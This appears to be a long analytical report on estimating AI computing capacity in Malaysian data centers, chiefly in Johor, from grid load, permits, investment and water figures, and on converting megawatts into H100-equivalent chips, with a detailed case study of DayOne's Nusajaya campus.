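Some of the gap arises because a company that plans a large campus secures power for all of it and then builds in phases. The utility company YTL Power has doubled its planned data-center capacity in Kulai, Johor, from 600 MW to 1.2 GW, according to Focus Malaysia. BusinessToday's *Malaysia’s Energy Sector Receive Fresh Boost From DC Growth* (2026) reports that its operating capacity in mid-2026 was 150 MW, with another 200 MW due by June 2027. An estimate of operating capacity based on the plan would therefore be eight times too high. The 150 MW was at "full utilisation" even though most of the planned capacity was not yet running. That phrase may mean only that tenants had rented all the space, since a tenant can pay for a megawatt before it installs the servers to use it.

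Operators also reserve enough power for the worst hour of the year, when it is very hot and every server is working hard, because they would rather pay for some unused capacity than hit the limit. The servers rarely all reach their maximum power together, so even a finished and fully equipped data center normally draws less than it has reserved.

Before any contract is signed, the same project can appear more than once in the records of connection requests. A developer that needs one site may ask about power at three. Two developers competing for the same tenant may each request 100 MW for it, though the tenant will use only 100 MW in total. There is no public estimate of how common such duplicates are in Malaysia. They should matter much less among signed agreements, because someone has to pay for every megawatt.

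But signed agreements can be speculative too. Many colocation operators and neoclouds in Johor still needed tenants for much of their capacity, and analysts and executives told Nikkei Asia that these companies were probably building ahead of demand. Power is scarce in good locations, so a company that has already reserved it can offer tenants a faster start than a rival that has not. TNB's promise to connect data centers within one year, down from three, should weaken this advantage somewhat.

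A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed contracts for a great deal of power before there was any AI demand for it, earmarking half of it for Chinese clients. He said they wanted to lock in the price, because the profit from serving those clients could outweigh the penalty for leaving the power unused.

This account comes from one unnamed person and is hedged ("may have signed"), and Mustaffa cites no contracts that would confirm the share. RHB lists 72% of TNB's data centers as originating from the United States and Singapore, but this seems to describe the operators, which can rent to anyone. DayOne, for example, has its headquarters in Singapore but began as the overseas business of GDS, one of China's largest data-center operators. RHB's figures and the source's account of the clients could therefore both be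 right.

If he is right and his "half" applies to all 4,500 MW at the operating sites, Chinese clients have a claim on 2,250 MW. All customers together drew only 1,054 MW in March 2026, so more than half of the Chinese share must have been idle even if nobody else was using any power. His statement is evidence of what operators expected to sell and doesn't show that half the chips running in Malaysia are used by Chinese companies. The American rule of November 2026 may yet cause some of these reservations to be cancelled.

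### How the ratio changes an estimate

Analysts who know only a site's reserved power have to guess what share of it is in use. Malaysia's totals suggest the order of magnitude of that share. The figures for the first half of 2025 come from mympcapital's *Electricity Demand Surge in Q2!* (2025), a blog post based on research by the investment bank Kenanga, and those for the end of the year come from Kenanga (2026). The reserved power for March 2025 in this table is the June total minus the reserved power of the three projects that TNB completed in between.

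| Date | Reserved power, completed projects | Measured load | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2,760 MW | 485 MW | 18% |
| June 2025 | 3,500 MW | 603 MW | 17% |
| December 2025 | 4,500 MW | 850 MW | 19% |
| March 2026 | 4,500 MW | 1,054 MW | 23% |

The load more than doubled in a year, but the ratio barely changed until 2026 because TNB kept connecting new sites. New buildings that have not filled up yet can't fully explain the low ratio. Even if all the load in March 2026 had come from projects completed a year earlier, those projects would have been using only 38% of their reserved power (1,054 / 2,760). Slow filling, later phases and spare margin must all play a part, but we can't separate their effects from the totals alone.

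Forecasters often assume much higher ratios. TransitionZero, a research group that models power systems, assumes that Malaysian data centers will use an average of 70% of their capacity in 2030, so 7 GW of data centers would consume 43 terawatt-hours a year. That ratio may be reasonable for mature sites, but applying it to the 4,500 MW of March 2026 would give 3,150 MW, three times what the data centers were drawing.

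For a single site, take a campus with 200 MW of reserved power and a PUE of 1.4:

IT power in use = reserved power × ratio / PUE

- At a ratio of 100%, the result is 143 MW.
- At 70%, it is 100 MW.
- At 23%, it is 33 MW.

At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, the same contract could correspond to between 33,000 and 143,000 chips, even if every server were an AI server. The low end may be lower still, because cooling tends to be less efficient in a half-empty building. For comparison, Epoch AI expects its estimates from satellite images and documents to be within a factor of 1.4 most of the time. A reservation alone is therefore a much worse guide to current computing than a clear view of the cooling equipment, though it may be a better guide to what the owner hopes to run in a few years.

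The national ratio is also a poor estimate of any one site's ratio. A campus that TNB connected last month may draw almost nothing, while an older one may be close to its limit. Multiplying each campus's reserved power by 23% would overestimate the new one's load and underestimate the old one's, possibly by a factor of three or four. The average is useful only for estimating the total load of many sites, and only for the date it was measured.

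Even measured load is inexact. According to the mympcapital post, data centers used 1,852 gigawatt-hours in the first half of 2025. That is an average of 426 MW over 4,344 hours, which is below the reported load for both March and June. TNB's load figures are therefore probably peaks or end-of-month readings, and the average load may be about 10 to 15% lower.

The load has kept growing since March 2026. In September the head of Malaysia's Energy Commission said that data centers had used a record 9.3% of the country's power in the second week of August, compared with an average of 7% for the year. She attributed some of the increase to cooling in the hot weather, so not all of it came from additional servers. If the 9.3% refers to the peninsula, and average demand that week was around 80% of April's peak, data centers used about 1,600 MW on average.

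Kenanga called the unused reservations a "reservoir of pent-up demand" and expected the racks to fill through 2026. That pace looks too fast. The load rose 24% in the first quarter, and three more quarters of the same growth would bring it to about 2,000 MW by the end of the year, less than half the 4,500 MW.

### What a steady load reveals

Most electricity use follows people's daily routines. Demand on Malaysia's grid typically peaks between 7:30 and 10 in the evening, when people come home and switch on air conditioners and cookers, according to The Star's *El Nino pushes up power demand* (2026). A data center draws almost as much power at four in the morning as it does in the evening. TNB could use this difference to find large data centers in its meter readings, including undeclared ones. It could also tell roughly when a hall started operating and how quickly the operator was filling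 it, which satellite images show only indirectly.

A steady load alone does not show what the servers are doing, because a rack that stores bank records can draw one just as a rack that trains a language model can. Koopmanschap and Barten list other customers with flat consumption, including cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and telephone exchanges. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest of these to distinguish from AI data centers, because they too are buildings full of processors running day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines in the United States, with an estimated total of 10,275 MW, and some individual mines reach 500 MW.

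More frequent load readings might help a little in identifying AI training. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all compute and then all wait for data at the same moments, which can make the load swing within seconds. Half-hourly or monthly readings average these swings away. Operators also have good reasons to smooth them with batteries or software, if only to protect the grid, and many smaller jobs running side by side would not produce them at all. The absence of swings would therefore not rule out training.

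TNB, the grid company, meters only the total electricity used by tenants who share a colocation campus. The operator knows how much each tenant uses because it bills them.

### Why a one-megawatt site does not stand out

Power data, like satellite images, become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten assess this by site size, using the rule of thumb that 1,000 H100e draw about 1 MW. At 10 MW there are few candidates. They cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above this size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Even with factories and mines included, a grid company could individually check every flat load of 10 MW on its network.

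This becomes far harder at 1 MW, because large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration also draw about that much around the clock. The number of data centers above 1 MW is also very uncertain, somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide. At 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100e, millions of ordinary businesses have a similar load.

According to Malaysia's own figures, 1 MW is about 0.005% of the peninsula's record peak demand, and total data-center load grew by 204 MW in the first quarter of 2026. That is more than 2 MW a day, so a new 1 MW cluster would account for less than half a day's normal growth. Yet the American remote-access rule begins to apply to a Chinese customer at roughly this size. Grid records can't be used to enforce that threshold unless somebody already suspects a particular address.

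Power data are more useful in combination with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws a constant 10 MW is worth visiting, and so is one that has rows of chillers but uses very little electricity. This comparison depends on the grid company's cooperation, because the public figures for Malaysia are totals and BIS has no right to read TNB's meters.

An operator that generates its own power avoids the grid company's meters. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and it is becoming an ordinary business plan in Malaysia. Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply* reports on a possible plant for DayOne's planned data center in Selangor. The Star's *Citaglobal, TNB Genco team up for TIZA AI data centre park* (2026) describes an off-grid supply of up to 1,300 MW for an AI park in Pahang. Both projects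 are only memorandums of understanding so far. Neither is secret, because TNB's own generation company is a partner in each, and a gas plant of that size would be easier to see in satellite images than the data halls beside it. But if the companies build them, Malaysia's grid load will no longer include all of its large data centers, and an analyst who divides that load by the number of sites will underestimate how much computing they do.

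## Building permits, investment approvals and company filings

A developer has to buy land, win approvals and borrow money before its data center draws any power, and each step produces documents. These can reveal the owner's name and the planned size long before anyone can photograph the building or measure its power use. But most describe only what is planned, and few name the tenant.

The table follows the stages of a typical project in order. It includes the American generator permit because that permit is a better measure of power than anything Malaysian agencies routinely publish.

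| Document | Who publishes it | Size | Timing | Owner or tenant | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Listed buyers or sellers, through the stock exchange | Land area | Date of the deal | Landowner, often a little-known subsidiary | The buyer resells the land or leaves it empty |
| State planning approval | Johor officials, mostly as totals | Buildings, water and power requested | When work may begin | Applicant | Designs change and projects stall |
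| Federal investment approval | Investment authority and ministries, as totals | Planned spending | Date of approval | Investor's home country | Spending takes years or never happens |
| Environmental and water permits | State officials, mostly as totals | Liters a day | Date of the allocation | Operator | The operator changes its cooling |
| Generator permit (US) | State or local regulators, often online | Number and power of generators | Planned installation | Operator or site owner | Later phases shrink, grow or stop |
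| Completion certificate | Rarely anyone; the project's architect or engineer issues it | Finished building | When people may occupy it | Building's owner | Tenants install and replace servers afterwards |
| Reports to shareholders and lenders | Listed companies; loan papers usually stay private | Planned, leased or running megawatts | Target dates | Sometimes the tenant | Companies revise their plans |

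### How Johor vets applications

On April 29, 2024, Johor's government formed a coordination committee of 20 agencies. The committee reviews a data-center project's water and electricity needs, its efficiency and the capacity of local utilities before the developer can seek planning permission, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). A project that fails this review may leave no planning file.

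The often-quoted rejection rate of 30% dates from the committee's first five months of vetting. New Straits Times' *Johor rejects 30 per cent of data centre bids* (2024) reports that the committee had turned down 4 of 14 applications from foreign operators, or 29%. Besides the doubts about water and energy use, some operators had chosen places without adequate utilities (Malay Mail, 2024). One rejection more or fewer would have moved the rate to 36% or 21%, so these 14 applications are a poor guide to how many projects fail today. By the second quarter of 2025, Johor had approved 42 projects and was reviewing seven more applications, according to EdgeProp.

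The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025) reports that Johor stopped approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers in November 2025. These are the two lowest of four industry grades for how well a site keeps running when equipment fails. A state official justified the ban by saying that these data centers use up to 50 million liters of water a day, as much as 200 times what higher-tier sites use. These numbers are hard to believe, because a year later the state put the combined treated water use of all 19 operating data centers at about 21 million liters a day.

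State officials also asked investors to postpone water-cooled expansions until at least mid-2027 (Kamil, 2025, *Johor Data Centres Told To Postpone Expansions Until 2027*). The new rules require reclaimed water (w.media, 2025, *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers*). By July 2026, developers also had to show where their electricity would come from, and renewable energy was increasingly a condition of approval (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out*). In late November 2026, Johor's chief minister again named water, energy and the environment as the main considerations (Berita Harian, 2026, *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan*).

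None of the criteria officials have described concerns the chips or the tenant. A developer could apparently meet all of them without telling the state who will rent the halls, though a monitoring law proposed by Malaysia's government may change this. One partial exception is a restriction on new data centers unrelated to AI, which Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 had been in place for nearly two years, according to *Malaysia is saying No the wrong types of Data Center* in the newsletter jssezmonitor. If the restriction worked, Johor's newest sites are more likely than its older ones to hold AI chips.

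### Why the project counts differ

The number of data centers in Johor depends partly on what officials count as one. A state answer of May 2026 listed 65 projects by land plot, so a campus on two plots could count twice, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Homeowner Raises Resale Concern Over Nearby Data-Center Work* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* gives Johor 76 of Malaysia's 187 operating and planned sites. A state official told the assembly that only 19 data centers in Johor were operating in November 2026, according to The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026).

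Some reports also repeat old counts. AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026), from a regional economic research office, lists 12 existing data centers in Johor with 396.9 MW and 28 future ones with 898.7 MW. It lists 54 existing data centers nationwide, with 504.9 MW. A Malaysian trade association gave the same national total for 2024, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions*. By March 2026, Malaysian data centers were drawing twice that much power. AsiaOne reports that the property consultancy JLL expects Johor's capacity to grow eightfold to 7,000 MW, which implies about 875 MW in mid-2026.

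### What Malaysia's investment approvals cover

The federal government mostly publishes approvals in money rather than megawatts. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) counted RM123.5 billion in approved investment across 86 data-center and cloud-computing projects in the first nine months of 2026. That is about US$30 billion at the exchange rate in Xinhua's *Malaysia's approved investments rise 20.7 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). Mustaffa's figure of "$38.9 billion" for the same sum is in Singapore dollars.

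Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all approved investment. News reports often put this figure next to MIDA's ranking of source countries, but that ranking covers every sector, including factories and oil fields, so it doesn't show who is paying for the data centers. Astro Awani's *Malaysia catat RM350.4 bilion pelaburan diluluskan pada sembilan bulan pertama 2026* gives the nine-month figures below, and Xinhua's *Malaysia's approved investments ease 0.2 pct to 22.83 bln USD in Q1* (2026) gives the first-quarter ones.

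| Source country, all sectors | January to March 2026 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | RM10.1 billion | RM60.0 billion |
| China | RM10.1 billion | RM38.6 billion |
| Singapore | RM6.7 billion | RM38.5 billion |
| Japan | RM21.5 billion | RM24.4 billion |
| Australia | Not in the top five | RM12.6 billion |

These figures can't be for data centers alone, because the five countries' totals add up to RM174.1 billion, about RM50 billion more than the total for data centers and cloud computing from all sources, including Malaysian investors. Johor's RM99.7 billion, the most of any state, also covers all sectors. The country ranking is also unstable. Japan led in the first quarter, but the United States was far ahead six months later, which a few very large approvals could explain.

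A breakdown for data centers alone would still give the investor's nationality, not the tenant's. If a Chinese company rents a hall from an American operator, the building counts as American investment. DayOne would presumably count as Singaporean, despite its Chinese origins.

Much approved investment is still at the planning stage. Malaysia's trade ministry told parliament that 60 data-center projects worth RM368.39 billion had won approval in peninsular Malaysia between the creation of a federal task force in 2025 and November 1, 2026. Four were operating, 13 were under construction and 43 were in planning, according to Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*. These planned projects probably also help explain why the trade minister's total of 23,500 MW is so far above the measured load.

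The ministries report different numbers of approvals. The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the Digital Ministry counted 27 projects worth RM225.97 billion under the same task force. The task force can hardly have approved 33 more in about two weeks, since it had received only some 40 applications in the year to mid-September, according to The Star's *Data centre task force receives over 40 applications in 2026* (2026). The ministries may be counting different stages of approval, or dividing campuses into projects differently. MIDA's count of 86 projects in nine months must be based on another definition, which includes cloud computing.

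Figures for actual investment are much lower than those for approvals. MIDA's *Malaysia's RM285.2 Billion Approved Investments* (2025) put approved foreign investment at RM150.8 billion for January to September 2025. Net foreign direct investment for the whole year was RM65.9 billion, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Statistics of Foreign Direct Investment (FDI) in Malaysia* (2026). The gap overstates how many projects fail, because companies spend the approved money over several years and the net figure subtracts money that investors withdrew.

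Analysts can make only a rough estimate of capacity from approved spending. Epoch AI assumes that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At those prices, the RM123.5 billion would pay for about 0.8 GW with servers and network equipment, or 2.5 GW without them. MIDA's total probably includes servers for some projects but not others, because cloud companies usually buy their own servers, while colocation operators don't buy their tenants' servers.

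### Water allocations as a rough check

Water permits are more directly tied to the physical facilities. EconoTimes reports that Johor's data centers originally applied for 73.088 million liters of treated water a day and that the state approved 21.277 million, or 1.05% of its output. The article gives the same number for actual use, so the number is more likely to be the approved limit than measured use.

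Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. If cooling towers evaporated the whole allocation, they would remove

21,277,000 × 0.67 / 24 ≈ 594,000 kilowatts, or about 590 MW

This is the right order of magnitude for Johor, but it could be too high or too low. Towers drain some of their water to keep minerals from building up, and operators may not use their full allocation, so the heat removed this way is probably less than 590 MW. But air-cooled sites and those using reclaimed water need little of this supply. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters its Johor data center runs solely on treated wastewater, although the state official said that all 19 operating sites receive water from the state's treatment plants. As more operators switch to reclaimed water, the allocation of treated water will become a worse guide to computing.

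### Generator permits as a measure of power

American air-quality permits offer a better estimate. Data centers normally need them because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and Epoch AI uses them to find the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the total, minus any spares, is close to the facility power. Take a permit for 50 generators of 3 MW each, five of them spares, at a site with a peak PUE of 1.4:

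Facility power = 45 × 3 MW = 135 MW

IT power = 135 MW / 1.4 ≈ 96 MW

This estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on the cooling equipment. An analyst who mistakes one type of cooling unit for another, as Epoch AI did at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, would notice that the figure from the generators is very different. The application may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the facility owner's name.

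The method gives too low an estimate when the generators cover only part of the load, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. The estimate is too high if the operator never builds everything in the permit. At Fairwater, for example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase in January 2025.

Public access to these records varies among American local governments and even more between countries. Malaysian figures are mostly published as totals, in press statements and answers to legislators, so outsiders can't check them site by site. In Johor, an analyst can count the generators in a sharp satellite image but has to guess the capacity of each, and assuming 3 MW instead of 2 MW raises the estimate by half.

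### Company reports and YTL's campus in Kulai

A completion certificate is firmer evidence that a building is finished than a photograph of its roof, but the halls may still have no servers. Companies' own reports can fill this gap. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate campus in Abilene, gave both the power capacity and the number of AI chips in its 2024 impact report. Loan documents may be even more detailed, but few become public. Bridge Data Centres' letter to its lenders was an exception.

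The campus of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL in Kulai, Johor, shows how public statements can establish a single project's area, planned capacity and schedule. The site covers 275 acres (111 hectares). In 2025 YTL told the South China Morning Post, in the article that The Star republished, that the campus would eventually have a capacity of 605 MW and that an early phase would open that May. Apart from rounding, this figure matches the 600 MW plan that YTL has since doubled to 1.2 GW. Of that 1.2 GW, 150 MW was operating in mid-2026 and another 200 MW is due by June 2027.

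These figures are consistent as a history of the project, but they imply very different sizes. Even if YTL meets its 2027 target, it will have only 350 MW, 29% of what it now plans. A land record would not have revealed the increase in planned capacity, since YTL could fit the larger plan on the same site by raising the density from about 5 to 11 MW per hectare. The 150 MW figure is compatible with an opening in May 2025 but doesn't confirm it, because the figure describes the campus a year later.

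It is also unclear whether YTL's 605 MW refers to IT power or facility power. At a PUE of 1.4, 605 MW of facility power would leave 432 MW for the computers. The customers are uncertain too. A YTL executive expected many clients that wanted to serve Southeast Asia from one place, while an investment manager in the same article called Chinese companies the main clients of Malaysian data centers. Both may be right, because Chinese online shops and video platforms have many users in Southeast Asia.

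The 600 and 605 MW figures both describe YTL's own plan, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene also drew on the cooling equipment and the chips, so they could expose a mistake in the company's figures. For Kulai, a list of generators and their capacities, or TNB's meter readings for the site, would provide a similar check.

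## Converting megawatts into numbers of AI chips

Import records list chips or servers, while satellite images, permits and meter readings mostly give megawatts. To compare the two, analysts have to convert power into chips. Epoch AI works in both directions. When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, the group calculates the site's power from them, and it trusts that result more than one based on cooling equipment. Usually it has only the power, so it divides:

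Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

- Chip power is the most that one chip draws by itself, according to the manufacturer's specifications. For an H100 it is 700 watts.
- Server overhead is the power of a whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, but the server that holds them can draw about 10.2, so the overhead is 1.82.
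- IT overhead allows for equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches and storage. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and an Nvidia reference design.

For an H100, the three factors come to

700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 1,450 W

so a megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100s. The rule of thumb of 1,000 H100e per megawatt is too high for H100s alone and too low for most newer Nvidia chips.

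The number of chips then has to be converted into H100-equivalents:

H100e = chip quantity × speed of the chip / speed of an H100

Both speeds are theoretical maximums for 8-bit operations. Nvidia's data sheets normally list speeds twice as high, which are possible only with "sparsity", a shortcut that doesn't apply to most uses. An analyst who halves the H100's listed speed but forgets to halve the newer chip's will double the estimate.

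### How much the type of chip matters

The table shows what Epoch AI's estimates imply for different chips. Most of the figures come from a copy of its dataset that Globaia (2026) made on September 4, 2026. Those for Meta's Aiken site come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to the database. Power per chip includes both overheads.

| Chip | Site | H100e per chip | Power per chip | H100e per MW |
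|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Alibaba, Zhangbei | 0.15 | 790 W | 190 |
| H100 | DayOne Nusajaya, buildings 1–2 | 1 | 1,450 W | 690 |
| B200 | CoreWeave, Norway | 2.5 | 2,090 W | 1,210 |
| B300 | Meta, Aiken | 2.5 | 2,210 W | 1,140 |
| B300 | DayOne Nusajaya, buildings 3–10 | 2.5 | 1,950 W | 1,300 |

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia slowed down to sell in China under the export rules. The B200 counts as 2.3 or 2.5 H100e, depending on the server type.

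A tenant that replaced its H100s with B200s would get about 75% more computing from the same power, possibly without any change that a satellite could detect. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, provides still more computing per megawatt. For a planned OpenAI site in Lordstown, Ohio, Epoch AI's figures imply 2,550 H100e per megawatt.

A wrong guess about the chips can cause a larger error than a wrong estimate of the power. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed that the site ran only on Huawei's Ascend 910C, and it now assumes a mixture that includes many H20s.

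### DayOne's campus at Nusajaya

DayOne owns one of the largest data-center campuses in Johor, in Nusajaya Tech Park. GDS founded the company in 2022 and, according to Capacity, it took its present name in January 2025 after the two separated. GDS kept a stake, which fell from 52.7% to 35.6% when DayOne raised new capital on December 31, 2024, according to the earnings call published by Fintool.

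In October 2026, Epoch AI put the campus at 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100e. That is about 40% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's database. The group reached the Nusajaya figure in three steps:

| Date | Buildings counted | IT power | H100e | H100e per added MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 1–2 | 50 MW | 34,400 | 690 |
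| January 22, 2026 | 1–6 | 240 MW | 281,670 | 1,300 |
| October 2, 2026 | 1–10 | 473 MW | 583,837 | 1,300 |

IT power grew about ninefold while computing capacity grew seventeenfold. The difference comes entirely from Epoch AI's assumption that the first two buildings hold 34,400 H100s and the other eight hold 217,467 B300s.

Epoch AI also estimates more computing per megawatt for the later buildings than for other sites with the same chip. It allows about 1,950 watts for each B300 at Nusajaya and 2,210 at Aiken. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) gives 84,000 H100e for 72 MW, or 1,170 per megawatt, for a mix of B200s and B300s. The Aiken wattage is 1.14 times the Nusajaya wattage, which matches the factor for IT overhead. Epoch AI may have left this factor out for Nusajaya or assumed a different kind of server. At Aiken's wattage per chip, the campus would have about 517,000 H100e, 11% fewer.

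The unknown owner of the chips makes Nusajaya unusual, since Epoch AI had named one for 86 of 96 sites, sometimes as a guess.

DayOne's borrowing suggests that the chips belong to its tenants, because the loans could pay for the campus but not for the chips. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that seven banks lent another RM15 billion in October 2026 to expand capacity in Johor, on top of RM15 billion from 2025. The total is about US$7.3 billion. At Epoch AI's standard prices, the land, buildings and utility works for 473 MW would cost $5.7 billion, and the servers and network equipment another $12.3 billion.

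### What the estimate rests on

Epoch AI combined several kinds of evidence and assumptions:

- It had two high-resolution satellite images, the later one from March 27, 2026, along with drone images. It used its cooling model to estimate power.
- It used DayOne's statements about how much capacity was in operation.
- It inferred the chip models from what Nvidia had been selling about three months before each group of buildings opened.
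- It allowed six months for the last four buildings to be finished and filled.
- It assumed that all ten buildings run AI, and left out three older ones.

The evidence for the first stage is good. In late 2024, DayOne reported 120 MW in operation in Johor. The three older buildings, which opened in 2023, have 69.5 MW of IT power, according to w.media's *GDS Launches Nusajaya Tech Park Data Center Campus in Johor* (2023). Adding the 50 MW of buildings 1 and 2 gives 119.5 MW, which closely matches DayOne's figure.

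Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of 240 MW is also consistent with DayOne's report at the time of 390 MW "in service" across Nusajaya and its second Johor campus, Kempas. Subtracting the 240 MW and the older buildings' capacity from that total leaves about 80 MW for Kempas, which is plausible. But Epoch AI counted buildings 3 to 6 as operational only because they looked complete.

The October figure is weaker because it is a forecast, even though its date has passed. In April 2026 the last four buildings looked mostly complete, with some construction continuing at the edges. Epoch AI expected them to take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity, so it projected full capacity on October 2. Globaia's copy of the dataset, made four weeks before that date, already contained the October entry and listed the last check as April 5. So 233 MW and 302,000 H100e, more than half of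 the computing attributed to the campus, depend on a construction schedule that no published image has confirmed.

DayOne's own figures suggest the schedule may have been too fast. The company's undated web page *Johor, Malaysia Data Center* still lists 390 MW in service but also mentions "over 478 MW of operational capacity" across both campuses. Epoch AI's 473 MW plus the 69.5 MW in the older buildings comes to more than 540 MW at Nusajaya alone. If the 478 MW is a recent figure and all the growth since January happened at Nusajaya, the ten buildings have about 328 MW and 396,000 H100e. The page may be out of date, though.

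### Which chips, and how much AI

The choice of chips for the later buildings is reasonable but unconfirmed. By January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). YTL's data center in Johor opened in October 2025 with Nvidia's GB200 systems, which contain B200s, chips of the same generation as the B300, according to w.media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025).

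The estimate is least certain for buildings 3 to 6. Epoch AI's timeline has no entry between the end of 2024 and January 2026, so some of these buildings may have opened in early or mid-2025, when tenants were more likely to install older chips. If buildings 3 to 6 hold H100s, their 190 MW supports about 131,000 H100e instead of 247,000. B200s would make much less difference. Even if all eight later buildings held B200s, the campus would have about 546,000 H100e.

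It is harder to judge how much of the space is for AI. DayOne advertises its campuses to "hyperscalers and enterprises", and both kinds of customer also run websites, databases and office software. Epoch AI left out the older buildings because the newer phase was reportedly the first in the region to support large-scale AI computing. That is evidence of what the newer halls can support, but it doesn't show that every tenant uses them for AI.

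Epoch AI was more cautious at several other sites. At Amazon's campuses in New Albany, Ohio, it attributes only about 44% of the IT power to leading AI chips, a share it inferred from the types of computing that Amazon rents out there. In Sines, Portugal, a building was finished and operating in October 2024, but Epoch AI counted no AI computing until April 2026, after the companies involved announced 12,600 Nvidia chips. At a site in Melbourne, it counted only the 18,400 announced chips, although it found more cooling equipment than they needed. Nobody has published a comparable list of services or chips for Nusajaya, so Epoch AI had no obvious basis for a lower share there.

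### Recalculating with other assumptions

The next table shows how the estimate changes if ordinary cloud services take up half the space and so use half the power, if all the chips are H100s, or if buildings 7 to 10 are still empty. The figures are in H100e.

| Assumptions | All power for AI | Half for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chips, 473 MW | 584,000 | 292,000 |
| Same chips with Aiken's power per B300, 473 MW | 517,000 | 258,000 |
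| Only H100s, 473 MW | 325,000 | 163,000 |
| Epoch AI's chips, buildings 1–6 only, 240 MW | 282,000 | 141,000 |
| Only H100s, buildings 1–6 only, 240 MW | 165,000 | 83,000 |

With all ten buildings in use, the range is 163,000 to 584,000 H100e, a factor of 3.6. If the last four are empty, the low end falls to 83,000. The power estimate is typically accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so all of these numbers could be lower. They are unlikely to be much higher, because 1.4 times 473 MW is 662 MW, far more than DayOne says it operates at both campuses together.

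The bottom of the range is improbable because a tenant fitting out a hall in 2026 would have little reason to fill it with a chip from 2022, unless it was moving old servers from elsewhere. The share of capacity used for AI and the state of the last four buildings are more serious uncertainties, and either could halve the estimate without anything unusual going on.

Racks of AI servers draw much more power than racks of ordinary servers, so a campus that uses half its floor space for ordinary servers could still use most of its power for AI.

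A campus can have room for more chips but less computing capacity in H100e, which matters for comparisons with import records. Epoch AI's assumptions imply about 252,000 physical chips at Nusajaya. If the campus used only H100s, it would have room for about 325,000 chips but 44% less computing capacity. An investigator who finds import papers for 300,000 chips can't tell whether they would fit unless the papers also give the chip model.

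### Why this is an upper estimate

In its database, Epoch AI usually estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing the site's IT power by the IT power per chip. This calculation assumes that AI servers running at maximum power use all of the site's available IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes its figures as power that the facilities "can already draw", so a hall with half its racks installed would get the same figure as a full one.

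Data centers normally have some empty space. At DayOne's former parent, GDS, customers were using 79.2% of the floor area in service on June 30, 2026 (GDS, 2026), and GDS is a much older business that has had longer to fill its halls. At that rate, 473 MW of finished capacity would have about 375 MW in use. DayOne's rate could be higher because it rents to very large customers that may take whole buildings at once, but customers can sign contracts well before they use the capacity. DayOne ended 2024 with 467 MW of contracted IT power across all its markets and expected to start billing for most of it within two years, according to Fintool.

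Malaysia's electricity figures also suggest that DayOne's halls were not full in early 2026. If tenants had been using all 390 MW that the company reported in January, its two campuses would have drawn about 546 MW at a PUE of 1.4, more than half of the 1,054 MW that all 36 data centers on TNB's network drew in March. In Malaysia Sun's *DayOne Secures Over 1GW Renewable Energy in Malaysia in Landmark TNB Partnership*, DayOne's chief executive calls the company TNB's largest customer, so a large share is believable. More than half seems too much, though a lower PUE would reduce the figure somewhat.

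The total could exceed 584,000 H100e. The three older buildings could hold another 48,000 H100s if tenants used those buildings for AI, and operators can limit each chip's power to fit more chips into a hall. But empty racks or ordinary cloud servers would lower the total by much more than these additions would raise it.

Only the tenants or the companies that sold them the servers could provide an actual chip count. DayOne could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much power each tenant uses. It filed confidentially for a US stock market listing in August 2026, according to w.media's *DayOne files confidentially for US IPO* (2026), and a public prospectus would probably show how full its halls are and how much it depends on its largest customers. The prospectus might still not give the number of chips, because a colocation operator doesn't need to know it.

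## Checking imported chips against the power available to run them

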